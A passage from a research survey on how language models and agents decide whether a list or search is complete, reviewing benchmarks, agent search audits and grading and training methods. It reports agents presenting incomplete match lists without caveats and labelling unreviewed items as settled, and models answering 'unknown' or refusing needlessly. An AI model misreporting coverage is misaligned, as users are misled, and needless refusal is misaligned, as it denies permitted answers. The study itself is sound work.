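The controls can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model handles every control correctly but always answers "unknown" about a missing fact. It gets all 128 × 3 = 384 control questions right. In the remaining scenarios, which test the rule, it also gets all 192 open-world questions right, along with the 96 of the 192 local questions where the property isn't complete. It therefore scores 672 out of 960, or 70%, without getting all three questions right in any scenario that tests the rule. A model that always treats missing facts as false also scores 70%.

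The table gives the average results over three runs.

| Model | All questions | Scenarios where the rule matters | Local rule, complete property ("false") | Local rule, incomplete property ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100.0% |
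| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

Llama 4 Scout's overall accuracy was barely above 70%, the score a model would get by treating all missing facts the same way. Under the local rule, Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models never treated a missing fact as false when the property was incomplete, but they missed 38% to 50% of the justified "false" answers, usually by answering "unknown". Their prompt included the rule that a missing fact of a complete kind is false, and that this "does not require an explicit negative fact".

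Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score makes it unlikely that the questions were unclear or that many of the official answers were wrong.

### When "unknown" becomes a needless request

Under-closure can also delay a decision. In another version of ClosureBench, the model has to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. If the record is complete and doesn't show that a service may deploy, the model should deny deployment. Maverick always denied it, but the other five models asked for more information in 21% to 46% of these cases.

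A third version of the test uses two sources. Source A is complete for certain kinds of facts, while Source B is always partial. Most models erred mainly by treating Source A as incomplete even for those kinds of facts. DeepSeek V4 Flash more often made the opposite error, treating silence from an incomplete source as "false" in 30% of the relevant cases. It failed to treat silence from the complete source as "false" in only 5%.

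Belardinelli and colleagues also changed which properties were complete during a conversation. At first none were, so the correct answer was "unknown". Then all of them were, so the correct answer became "false". Finally, a shorter list of complete properties replaced the full one. Models nearly always moved correctly from "unknown" to "false", but some went back to "unknown" when the list shrank, even if it still included the property in question. Llama 4 Scout made this mistake in 97% of such conversations, Mistral Medium in 33% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4%. These models may have reacted to the list getting shorter without checking which properties were still on it.

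### Why the two benchmarks find different errors

CROWN-QA mostly finds unjustified "no" answers, while several models tested on ClosureBench answer "unknown" when "no" is justified. Task design may explain the difference. CROWN-QA's hardest records give only indirect signs that something is missing, and a model that overlooks them will answer "no". ClosureBench presents formal facts and rules with an explicit "unknown" option, and a missing approval can look like missing information even when the prompt defines it as a denial.

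Another formal test found many needless "unknown" answers. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave models premises in logical notation and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" for 41.5% of the conclusions that the premises did settle, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 72.6%, although the prompt discouraged answering "unknown" unnecessarily. This is only indirect evidence about completeness, because the models may simply have failed to find the proof.

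A formal task doesn't always make models cautious, however. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested models on logic programs with circular rules that use "not", under four stated interpretations of "not". Under one of these, the correct answer was sometimes "undefined". Llama 3 8B gave a definite yes or no in 74% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 32B in 71%, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B answered correctly in 91%. DeepSeek's figure exaggerates the problem, since the model often reached "undefined" in its reasoning but then gave a different final answer.

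The choice of model also matters. On the same ClosureBench scenarios, Llama 4 Scout got 18% right and Llama 4 Maverick, from the same family, got 99% right. Qwen and Gemma made opposite errors on the same conference proceedings.

But the same model can also switch from one error to the other. DeepSeek V4 Flash under-closed on the basic ClosureBench questions and mostly over-closed when there were two sources. Given only the rule, Qwen over-closed more than it under-closed on CROWN-QA's invented records, but answered "unknown" to every question about the real proceedings. So neither the task nor the model fully explains the errors, and a model doesn't have a fixed level of caution across tasks.

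No model was tested on both benchmarks, so the results cannot show how much each factor contributes. A better comparison would test the same models on records with stated coverage and records with implied coverage, keeping the facts and possible answers the same.

### Recall from parameters and stronger models

Both benchmarks put all the evidence in the prompt, so neither tests whether a model can judge how complete the knowledge in its parameters is. A model could score perfectly on both and still claim that a badly incomplete list from memory is complete.

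The benchmarks also leave out evidence gathering. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores whether an agent looked in the expected places before saying that something didn't happen, and *MExAS* (2026) examines whether agents admit that a search was incomplete.

Stronger models seem able to follow a stated rule. In Bao and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% under all four interpretations of "not", while the three small open models scored between 31% and 74%. The main test used programs of one fixed size, so it doesn't show that the stronger models would succeed on much larger ones. But the needless "unknown" answers in ClosureBench probably don't come from a general limit of current models.

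Whether stronger models can infer coverage is less certain, because CROWN-QA tested no model more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested what agents do when a search may have returned only one of several matching records. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". Two reservations match, so an agent that cancels the displayed one without asking is treating it as the only match.

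The table shows how often agents acted on such requests without asking. The three newer models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search reveals | Older models, average | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
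| One record and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

When only one record existed and the search made that clear, the newer models acted in 96% to 100% of runs, so they weren't just being cautious. They also opened the second record every time the search included it in its count. But they often acted when the only warning that the search returned just the first match was in the tool's description. Even these models can overlook a plain statement that the results are incomplete when it isn't next to them.

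The last row shows a different kind of failure. The tool's description resembled that of a tool that lists every match, so a model that trusted it could not tell that a record was missing. Zhao and colleagues treat this mainly as a fault in the tool.

A user's own completeness claim can make models more likely to act when they shouldn't. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues added a sentence such as "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" to the request, although the search still reported two. With the added sentence, 18 older models that reliably acted when there was one record acted in 78% of runs, up from 65%.

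## Completeness claims after searching or reading

When a model recalls a list from its parameters, nobody can look up which facts it failed to retrieve. During a search, however, the software that runs the model can record which sources the model queried, which documents it opened, which requests failed, and when each of these happened. If the model uses this record when it writes the answer, it can say "I found none in these sources as of today" instead of "there are none".

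### Four results that look like "none"

Suppose someone asks an AI agent whether a company's engineers have written a report on Tuesday's outage. The agent searches and finds no report. This can happen for at least four reasons.

| What happened | Example | What the agent can say |
|---|---|---|
| No match in a complete source | All outage reports go into one archive, and the agent searched all of it | "No" |
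| No match in a partial source | Some teams keep their reports elsewhere | "There is none in the archive" |
| Failed lookup | The archive didn't respond | "I couldn't check" |
| Outdated record | The agent searched a copy of the archive from Wednesday | "There was none as of Wednesday" |

For a search, r in the formula for failed recall is the chance that the search would have found the report if it existed. This chance is close to 1 for the complete archive. It is 0 for the failed lookup, so the agent learns nothing from it about whether the report exists.

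Software can easily lose these distinctions by passing the model an empty list in all four cases. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which presents a method for specifying how companies' agents must behave, gives the example of an agent that assumes a facility has no capacity because its database timed out. The method labels every lookup as resolved, an empty match, an error or stale, and forbids turning an empty match or an error into a default value such as zero. Whether an empty match justifies "no" depends on the source's coverage, which people should check beforehand using the actual data. They should also test the source with the agent's own access rights, because the agent may not have access to all the records an analyst can see.

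One of Song's rules would cause under-closure if applied literally. It requires the agent to abstain or refer the question to a human whenever a required lookup isn't "resolved", and an empty match doesn't count as resolved. The agent could then never answer "no" from a complete archive. The coverage rule avoids this if whoever writes the specification marks the archive as complete. Song illustrates the method with constructed cases and reports no experiment on a named model, so the paper can't show how often agents confuse the four results.

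### Finding every matching document

*MExAS*, a November 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, tests whether agents can find every document in a collection that meets a condition. The agent gets a question and a folder with one file per document, and it saves its list of matches to a file. It can write and run programs but has no internet access. Every document already has a label, so the researchers can measure recall exactly. Between 3.7% and 8.4% of the documents in each collection match.

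They tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Each agent searched ten random halves of each collection. The table gives the average recall.

| What the agent had to find | Documents in full collection | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that contradict a passage | 290,956 | 20% | 26% | 75% |
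| Claims that several articles don't support | 7,248 | 73% | 75% | 88% |
| Claims that Wikipedia tables or text refute | 50,505 | 55% | 60% | 86% |
| Programs that fail a judge's hidden tests | 6,109 | 65% | 78% | 96% |
| Court decisions with a wrong summary of a cited case | 50,579 | 24% | 34% | 34% |
| Legal passages that cite one of four cases | 60,139 | 52% | 74% | 77% |
| Contract clauses of four types | 8,306 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
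| Trials in which a treatment lowered an outcome | 8,162 | 78% | 86% | 97% |
| Clinical texts with a medical error | 4,676 | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Papers that report one of five drug reactions | 7,108 | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Average | | 63% | 70% | 82% |

The agents could judge individual documents well. On samples of 100 documents, half of which matched, their F1 scores were 92.9% to 94.0%. When they had to search the collections, the scores were 56.4% for Sol, 61.0% for Astra and 64.4% for Opus.

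This gap of about 30 points overstates how much harder searching is, because matches are much rarer in the collections than in the samples. Opus's scores on the samples imply that it wrongly accepted about 5% of the documents that didn't match. If it judged every document with the same accuracy in a collection where 5% match, its precision would be about 49% and its F1 about 64%, the same as its actual search score. Recall is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how rare matches are. It also fell, from about 93% for all three agents to between 63% and 82%.

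Wrong labels also lowered the agents' measured precision. An AI reviewer examined 1,000 documents that were scored as wrongly returned, and judged the original label to be wrong for 58.5% of them. The researchers didn't run the same check on documents the agents had missed.

Larger collections reduced recall most for the Codex agents. As the collections grew from 10% to 100% of their full size, average recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% for Sol and from 84.3% to 53.1% for Astra. For Opus it fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%, but Opus cost much more to run. The next table gives the total cost of one run on half of each collection, and compares the agents with a simple program that passed every document to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model.

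| System | Precision | Recall | Tokens used per token in the collections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 43.5% | 80.8% | 1.61 | $29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9% | 62.8% | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 69.6% | 0.08 | $173 |
| Opus 5.5 | 60.9% | 81.9% | 2.56 | $317 |

The program read every document and still missed about one match in five. So an agent can truthfully say it has read everything and still be wrong that it has found every match. Before claiming to have found them all, it needs evidence that it judged the documents correctly as well as evidence that it read them all.

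### Searching by rule and reading in batches

The Codex agents mostly wrote programs to filter the documents. To find contradictions in the full collection of 290,956 records, Sol printed 295 of them and wrote rules that looked for signs such as negation and conflicting dates. It ran the rules on all the records, inspected some of the matches, revised the rules and returned 3,260 records. The rules found 2,057 of the 11,638 contradictions, a recall of 18%, although the model received no text from 99% of the records.

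Such rules miss whatever their author didn't anticipate. In the programming collection, Sol ran the submissions on the sample tests in each problem statement and concentrated on the failures. But 221 of the 305 rejected programs passed those samples and failed only the judge's hidden tests, and Sol missed 197 of these. Astra screened factual claims by checking whether their words appeared in the evidence. It missed a claim that swapped two reviewers' ratings because both numbers were in the evidence.

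Astra's program for that task also made a closed-world assumption by labeling every claim that Astra hadn't reviewed as "not refuted". It gave each of these labels a confidence of 72% to 90%, based only on how many of the claim's words appeared in the evidence. Astra missed 404 refuted claims in that run, and the text of 269 of them had never reached the model.

Opus usually divided the documents among copies of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. For the contradictions, it created 179 batches and told the Haiku agents to read each record instead of writing filtering rules. The agents marked 5,161 of their answers as unsure. Opus checked 30 of these, judged about 23 to be real contradictions, and returned all 5,161. According to the labels, only 26% of the 5,161 were correct. Including them raised recall from 68% to 80% but lowered precision from 67.5% to 55%.

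Even with this approach, Opus didn't always give the Haiku agents the whole text. For drug reactions, it searched for keywords and sent the agents only the first seven matching sentences of each article. One article had 18 such sentences, and the one suggesting that a drug might have caused the patient's low platelet count wasn't among the seven. A Haiku agent gave the article a low score without opening it, so Opus left it out.

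Reading more didn't always help either. On the court decisions, the Haiku agents saw most of the text of 81% of the documents, but recall was only 34%. Opus had found 80% of the matches in the sample of 100 decisions. Part of the difference may be because the researchers used a weaker model for the reading to save money.

### What the agents told the user

*MExAS* also examined the final messages from the 300 runs on half-size collections. If an agent had information showing that it had read 4% of the records, it could have reported this to the user in its final message.

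| Agent | Said that results might be incomplete | Mentioned only a limitation of the method | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the agent didn't acknowledge that it might have missed something. The user had asked for every match, so a list without a caveat implies that it is complete, even if the agent didn't write "these are all of them". The 16 exceptions were 14 searches for contradictions and two for refuted claims. None of the 20 Codex runs on the court decisions included such a warning, although the agents found only 24% and 34% of the matches there.

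A useful warning can be short, as one of the exceptions shows. The agent wrote that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed", so the user knows what the search covered and how much remains.

Opus warned its users far more often, in 99 of 100 runs. Because the warning almost always appeared, it couldn't help users tell a nearly complete list from a poor one, and recall ranged from 26% to 100%. Opus's estimates of what it had missed could also be wrong. After listing 501 programs from the full programming collection as failures, it wrote that the true number was probably somewhat higher. The judge had rejected 305. Opus was right that it had missed some failures, 11 in all, but 207 of the programs it listed had passed.

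The comparison doesn't isolate the models, because Codex and Claude Code give them different instructions and tools. The prompt also didn't ask for a report on coverage, so the audit doesn't show what the agents would have said if asked.

### Did the agent look in the right places?

A final message is weak evidence of what an agent did, so Flynt designed GroundEval to check the log of the agent's searches. In one of its three parts, called Silence, the agent must determine whether something happened, such as whether anyone wrote a report after a customer complaint. Whoever writes the test specifies in advance which event should follow which, and where the second event would be recorded. GroundEval scores the answer and the search separately, weighting the answer 30% and the search 70%.

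Flynt tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 39 Silence questions about an invented company, with 22,530 events spread over nine systems such as email and chat. One question was whether a page involving an employee named Jamie had appeared in the company's internal wiki on March 2, 2026. The agent answered that it hadn't, but the page existed. It was one of 11 items in the places the agent should have checked, and the agent never opened it.

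Flynt gave the question and the agent's answer to two AI judges without the log or the correct answer. ChatGPT 5.5 scored the answer 0.85 out of 1, and Kimi K2.6 scored it 0.9 and praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki). GroundEval gave the answer zero and the whole run 0.19. Without the log, the judges could only assess whether the explanation sounded plausible. They might have done better with it, but Flynt didn't test this.

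On the Silence questions, the agent scored 0.359 for its answers and 0.421 for its searches. The same model scored 0.487 for its answers without tools. The two answer scores correspond to 14 and 19 correct answers out of 39, so the lower score with searching could be due to chance. The test used one model and one invented company, so the results are weak evidence about agents in general.

GroundEval's method itself relies on the claim that the author's list of places to check is complete. An agent can check every place on the list and still wrongly answer "no" if someone has filed the report elsewhere.

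### Noticing missing text

An agent can also open the right document and fail to notice that part of it is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to code.

Of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1, at 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes. Added lines were much easier to find than removed ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead, three of the models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

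Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the models' attention mechanism, which has no token to draw on where a line was removed. Putting a visible marker in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. But the marker also made the task easier by showing the model where to look.

These scores are now out of date, although the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists 71.2% as the best. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making AI tests easier to reproduce, describes a new run on 3,278 of the examples. Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists May 2026 scores of 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on code changes.

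The model's low score on code now comes from reporting omissions that aren't there, and no longer from overlooking real ones. According to *Croissant Tasks*, the model listed an average of 13.1 lines for each of 887 code changes, when only 3.8 were missing, and 8,277 of the lines it listed were wrong. That leaves about 3,340 correct ones, which is nearly every missing line. Recall was close to 100% and precision about 29%, which gives the leaderboard's F1 of 44.7%.

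Readers rarely have the complete original to compare with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines this harder case with AI judges that review clinical notes. A judge can quote a wrong dose from the note, but it has no text to quote for an omission. A second round of checking upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses, 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Markers can't help here, because placing them requires already knowing where the gaps are.

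The best judge instructions found by an automated search had the judge list the items that a note should contain. The judge could then find omissions by checking the note for each item, but it would catch a missing allergy only if "allergies" was on the list.

### Checking a sample of what a search rejected

People who review research literature face the same problem as the agents in *MExAS*. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 2,112 papers that might concern data on software security flaws, and initially selected 1,298. When they rechecked 808 papers they had excluded, they found that 217 belonged in the review.

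That left 591 excluded papers. A second reader checked 122 of these and found seven more that belonged, which brought the review to 1,522 papers. After adjusting for the way they had drawn the sample, Nong and colleagues estimated that 4.5% of the exclusions were mistakes. Applied to the 469 papers nobody had reread, this rate implies about 21 further omissions, so

screening recall = 1,522 / (1,522 + 21) ≈ 98.6%

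The 95% confidence interval runs from 97.5% to 99.8%, or from about 39 missing papers down to three. Unlike mark and recapture, this method doesn't need two lists that miss different items, because the second reader looks directly at what the selection rejected. But it depends on that reader's judgment.

An agent could do the same with little extra work. A random sample of 500 of the records Sol rejected in its search for contradictions would have contained about 17 contradictions on average. From that, Sol could have estimated that it had missed more than 9,000, several times as many as it had found. But a sample with no contradictions wouldn't have justified the claim "these are all". Even if 0.6% of the rejected records, or about 1,700, were contradictions, a sample of 500 would contain none of them about one time in 20.

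Nong and colleagues state that their 98.6% applies only to the papers their searches returned. They searched only in English, several databases limited the results per query, and one was sometimes unavailable. A paper they missed for any of these reasons was never among the 2,112, so rereading the exclusions couldn't have found it.

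## Training and grading models to state the scope of a claim

An agent that has read 4% of the records can easily say so, but most of the Codex agents in *MExAS* didn't. Whether a model reports the limits of what it knows depends partly on what its developers reward in training and in the tests they use to compare models.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after training that was meant to stop it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", and got three different wrong dates. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, whereas "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular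 benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone. If graders deducted a point for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the other model would score −4.

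OpenAI says that under its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, expressing uncertainty or asking a clarifying question is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. The first version, from May 2024, also ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be calibrated and open about its confidence. These norms discourage both needless hedging and false confidence, but a model can violate them and still do well on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

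Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold t, with a wrong answer costing t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. Some human exams, such as older versions of the American SAT, also took off marks for wrong answers.

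Stating the confidence threshold for answering matters because heavier penalties for wrong answers favor more cautious models. If the instructions don't disclose the penalty, the ranking depends partly on how well each model's default caution happens to match it. Kalai and colleagues also want established benchmarks to state a threshold and penalize errors accordingly, since a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh many that reward guessing.

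### When to call a list complete

The same reasoning applies to "that is all". Suppose a completeness claim earns 1 point if it is true and loses k points if it is false, while a scoped statement such as "these are the ones I found in the archive" earns 0. If the list is complete with probability q, the claim earns q − k(1 − q) on average. It is worth making only if

q > k/(1 + k)

With k = 3, the threshold is 0.75. The list of eight films, each recalled with probability 0.95, was complete with probability 0.66. Calling it complete would earn 0.66 − 3 × 0.34 = −0.36 on average, so the model should state the list's scope instead. To reach the threshold, it would have to recall each film with probability of about 0.965, or 0.99 if there were thirty.

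The right k depends on what the user will do with the answer. Someone choosing a film loses little if the list is incomplete. A patient who reads "these are all the drugs you must avoid" could be badly hurt by an omission, so even k = 19, which puts the threshold at 0.95, may be too low.

If a grader only punishes false claims of completeness, a model can't do better than never claiming completeness. Suppose a correct claim earns b points and a false one loses k points. The model should then claim completeness only when its confidence exceeds k/(b + k). With k = 3, lowering b from 1 to 0.1 raises this threshold from 0.75 to 0.97. At b = 0, the model should hedge unless it is certain, and even then it gains nothing by claiming completeness.

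We can apply this scoring to CROWN-QA, a benchmark by Min and colleagues that pairs complete and partial records. Half its records justify answering "no". Suppose a justified "no" earns 1 point, an unjustified "no" loses 3 and "unknown" earns 0. The average score is then (1 − U)/2 − 3O/2, where O is the over-closure rate and U is the under-closure rate.

| Model or strategy | Prompt without the rule | Prompt with the rule and reasoning |
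|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.17 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 12B | −0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| Always "unknown" | 0 | 0 |
| Always "no" | −1 | −1 |

Without the rule, all three models would have scored better by answering "unknown" every time. The scores show that a penalty of 3 makes that strategy hard to beat, even though a correct "no" earns a full point. Nobody had told the models about a penalty, and they might behave differently if they knew of one.

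Tests in which a model lists items need a separate score for the claim that the list is complete. An F1 score compares only the items, so a list gets the same score whether the model adds "these are all of them" or "there may be others". The item score is still needed, because otherwise a model could score well by naming two easy items and adding "there may be more".

### What different wordings commit a speaker to

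Scoring every scoped statement as 0 treats them all alike, but they differ a great deal in what they tell the user. Take someone who asks which grants they can apply for:

| Wording | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| "This is the only grant open to you" | Any other grant open to them |
| "This is the only one I know of" | Another grant that the speaker knows of |
| "This is the only one in the city's register as of June" | Another suitable grant in the register in June |
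| "You can apply for at least these" | A grant on the list that isn't open to them |

"The only one I know of" is easy to justify, but how informative it is depends on the chance that the speaker would have recalled another grant if one existed. From the official who runs the city's grants, it is nearly as informative as "the only one". Users can't judge how informative it is from a language model, because they have no way to find out that chance. The statement is also false if the model would name a second grant when asked about it directly, because the model then had the fact and failed to retrieve it.

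Naming the register and the date is more useful, because another person can check the claim and see where to look next, perhaps in a national register or among grants announced since June. But if the register lists every grant the user could get, the evidence justifies saying "the only one". Mentioning the register without saying that it is complete would then be the wrong answer, because it leaves the user searching for grants that don't exist. "This is the only one, because every grant has to be in the register" gives both the conclusion and the reason.

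"At least these" leaves open whether there are other grants. That suits a list with known gaps, but many readers will take it as a hint that more exist.

A disclaimer such as "this list may not be complete" is informative only if the model uses it selectively. Suppose half of a model's lists are complete. If the model adds the disclaimer to every list, a list with the disclaimer is still complete half the time, so the user learns nothing from it. If the model adds it to 90% of the incomplete lists and 20% of the complete ones, a list with the disclaimer is incomplete 82% of the time and a list without it 11% of the time. The user still doesn't know where the gap is unless the model says something more specific, such as "I didn't check anything after June."

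### Training a model to state its confidence

Some researchers train models to state calibrated confidence in words or numbers, meaning that claims they call 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. For a list, the model would state the probability c that the list is complete. One way to train this is with the Brier score, which penalizes the model by (c − 1)² if the list is complete and c² if it isn't. If the true probability is q, the average penalty is smallest at c = q, so the model does best by giving its actual estimate.

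Graders should score a model's stated percentages with a measure such as Brier loss, and not just check that they are right on average. A model whose lists are complete 60% of the time could attach "60% likely to be complete" to every list and be perfectly calibrated, but the statement would be as uninformative as a blanket disclaimer. Its average Brier loss would be 0.24. A model that correctly gave half its lists a 95% chance of being complete and the rest 25% would also average 60%, but would have a lower loss of about 0.12.

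Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, object to hedge words because people interpret "possibly Los Angeles" differently and it is unclear what a program that uses the answer should do with "possibly". Kalai and colleagues add that exact probabilities can sound absurd, as in being "1/365 certain" of a birthday. They would instead judge a model by whether, given a threshold t, it produces the most useful answer in which it is at least t confident. For a list, that answer might claim that the list is complete, claim completeness only within a smaller scope, or give the names without claiming completeness.

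### Less specific answers and prediction sets

Jiang and colleagues have a model retreat to a vaguer answer when it is unsure. Asked for the largest US city, a model that wavers between Los Angeles and New York can answer "a coastal city", which is true. (New York is the largest by population and Sitka, Alaska, by area.) Their method works as follows:

1. Ask the model the question many times and group the answers that mean the same.
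2. Start with the most common answer, then have a language model add other groups of answers in batches, choosing those closest in meaning first. Each batch is meant to bring the set up to the next preset share of all the answers. For the date of Brexit, a set that starts with 2020 takes in 2019 before 2016.
3. Have a language model write a claim that covers everything in the set and excludes the remaining answers.
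4. Use questions with known answers to find how large the set must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

A model with 7 billion parameters was right more often than GPT-4o on SimpleQA because it gave less specific answers. Jiang and colleagues also checked 53 of the rewritten claims by hand, comparing the answers each claim allowed with those it was supposed to allow. Precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.91, so the wording often allowed an answer it was not supposed to.

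This method makes an answer such as "Los Angeles" safer by broadening it to cover more possible answers, whereas a claim about a complete list needs a narrower scope. For example, "Only Curie and Pauling have won two Nobel Prizes" becomes true when limited to prizes in different fields. A model that has learned to be vague might instead write "a few scientists have won two", which is safe but omits the names and the scope. Jiang and colleagues tested questions with a single answer, so their results don't show whether a model can learn to narrow a scope.

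The statistical guarantee in the last step comes from conformal prediction, a way to build sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. In the simplest version, a researcher takes 99 questions with known answers, has the model rank its candidate answers to each, and notes how far down the ranking the right answer is. The 90th smallest of those 99 depths becomes the cutoff. For a new question of the same kind, the set of candidates down to that cutoff contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the model never produces the right answer to ten or more of the 99 questions, no cutoff can give this guarantee, so the researcher can detect poor recall that repeated questioning would hide.

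A prediction set is also a claim of completeness, because "the answer is one of these three" means that no other answer is right. The guarantee limits how often that claim is false, but it covers questions with one right answer, not lists of all the right answers. To extend it to lists, researchers would need calibration questions with complete reference lists, and would have to count a set as correct only if it contained every right answer. Such a set would also include wrong answers, so the model could say "every winner is among these twelve names" but not "these twelve won".

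The guarantee is an average over questions like those used for calibration, so 90% overall could mean 99% for famous prizes and 81% for regional ones. If the calibration questions are all about prizes awarded before the training cutoff, the guarantee doesn't cover later prizes.

An earlier conformal method, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to Mohri and Hashimoto, deletes uncertain claims from a long answer until the rest is reliable enough. On a list of people who have won two Nobel Prizes, it might delete Sharpless and leave four correct names. Deleting names makes a list less likely to be complete, so a system that uses this method should also remove any statement such as "that is all".

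### Training on paired evidence

Another approach is to train the model on the same question with and without enough evidence. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, built 2,400 sets of examples from questions that need two or more facts. Each set pairs one question with four versions of the evidence: unrelated text, some of the necessary facts, all of them, and all of them plus extra material. The model, Qwen2.5 3B, learned to abstain on the first two versions and answer on the others.

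The training compares the probability of the correct answer with that of abstaining:

s = log P(answer) − log P(abstain)

It pushes s below zero while a fact is missing and above zero once the evidence is sufficient. An extra penalty applies if s doesn't change clearly between the second version and the third.

| Training | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Answered once it was sufficient | Switched at the right point |
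|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Abstention as an extra token | 92.5% | 93.0% | 78.1% |
| Paired evidence with penalties | 93.4% | 83.3% | 80.7% |

The score in the last column, like CROWN-QA's pair score, is zero for a model that always answers or always abstains. The new method scored slightly higher than the older one, which also trained on all four versions but without the extra penalties. However, when it had enough evidence to answer, the new method declined 17% of the time, compared with 7% for the older one. When the researchers added more supporting or harmless text, the new method kept its answer 72% of the time and the older one 90%. On separate questions that the evidence couldn't answer, the new method gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time and the older one 10.1%. There is therefore only a weak case for the extra penalties, but a strong one for including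 insufficient evidence in training.

*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a model on a payphone problem that was missing the sentence giving the initial rate, and the model then abstained more often on other unanswerable problems. Training on an otherwise identical problem with that sentence restored produced no such gain, and the model's accuracy was 66.1%, about the same as before training (66.9%). So the gain didn't come simply from the topic or wording of the training problem.

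Training on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, has also produced large gains. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, used this method to train Qwen2.5 14B to reject causal claims that the evidence didn't support, such as conclusions from a survey that most people hadn't answered. The test prompts told the model to act on an analysis and didn't ask whether the analysis was sound.

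| Version of the model | Refused unsupported claims correctly | Refused sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 8.9% |
| After training | 100% | 1.1% |
| After training with claims and answers shuffled | 5% | 91.1% |

When the training examples rewarded refusal without connecting it to the evidence, as in the shuffled version, the model refused nearly everything. The gain came mainly from the example answers. The version trained only on them also scored 100%, so the rewards may have contributed nothing. The evidence is also limited because there were 40 unsupported claims per version, only five of the 281 sound claims came from outside the training distribution, and the raters were language models.

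Rewards for abstaining can also make a model too cautious, as *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains. When evidence is insufficient, the model earns its reward just by abstaining, but when evidence is sufficient, it has to accept the evidence and then answer correctly. If it succeeds at that only 60% of the time, abstaining earns reward more reliably. The paper proposes adding irrelevant passages to sufficient evidence so that the model practices answering from messy material.

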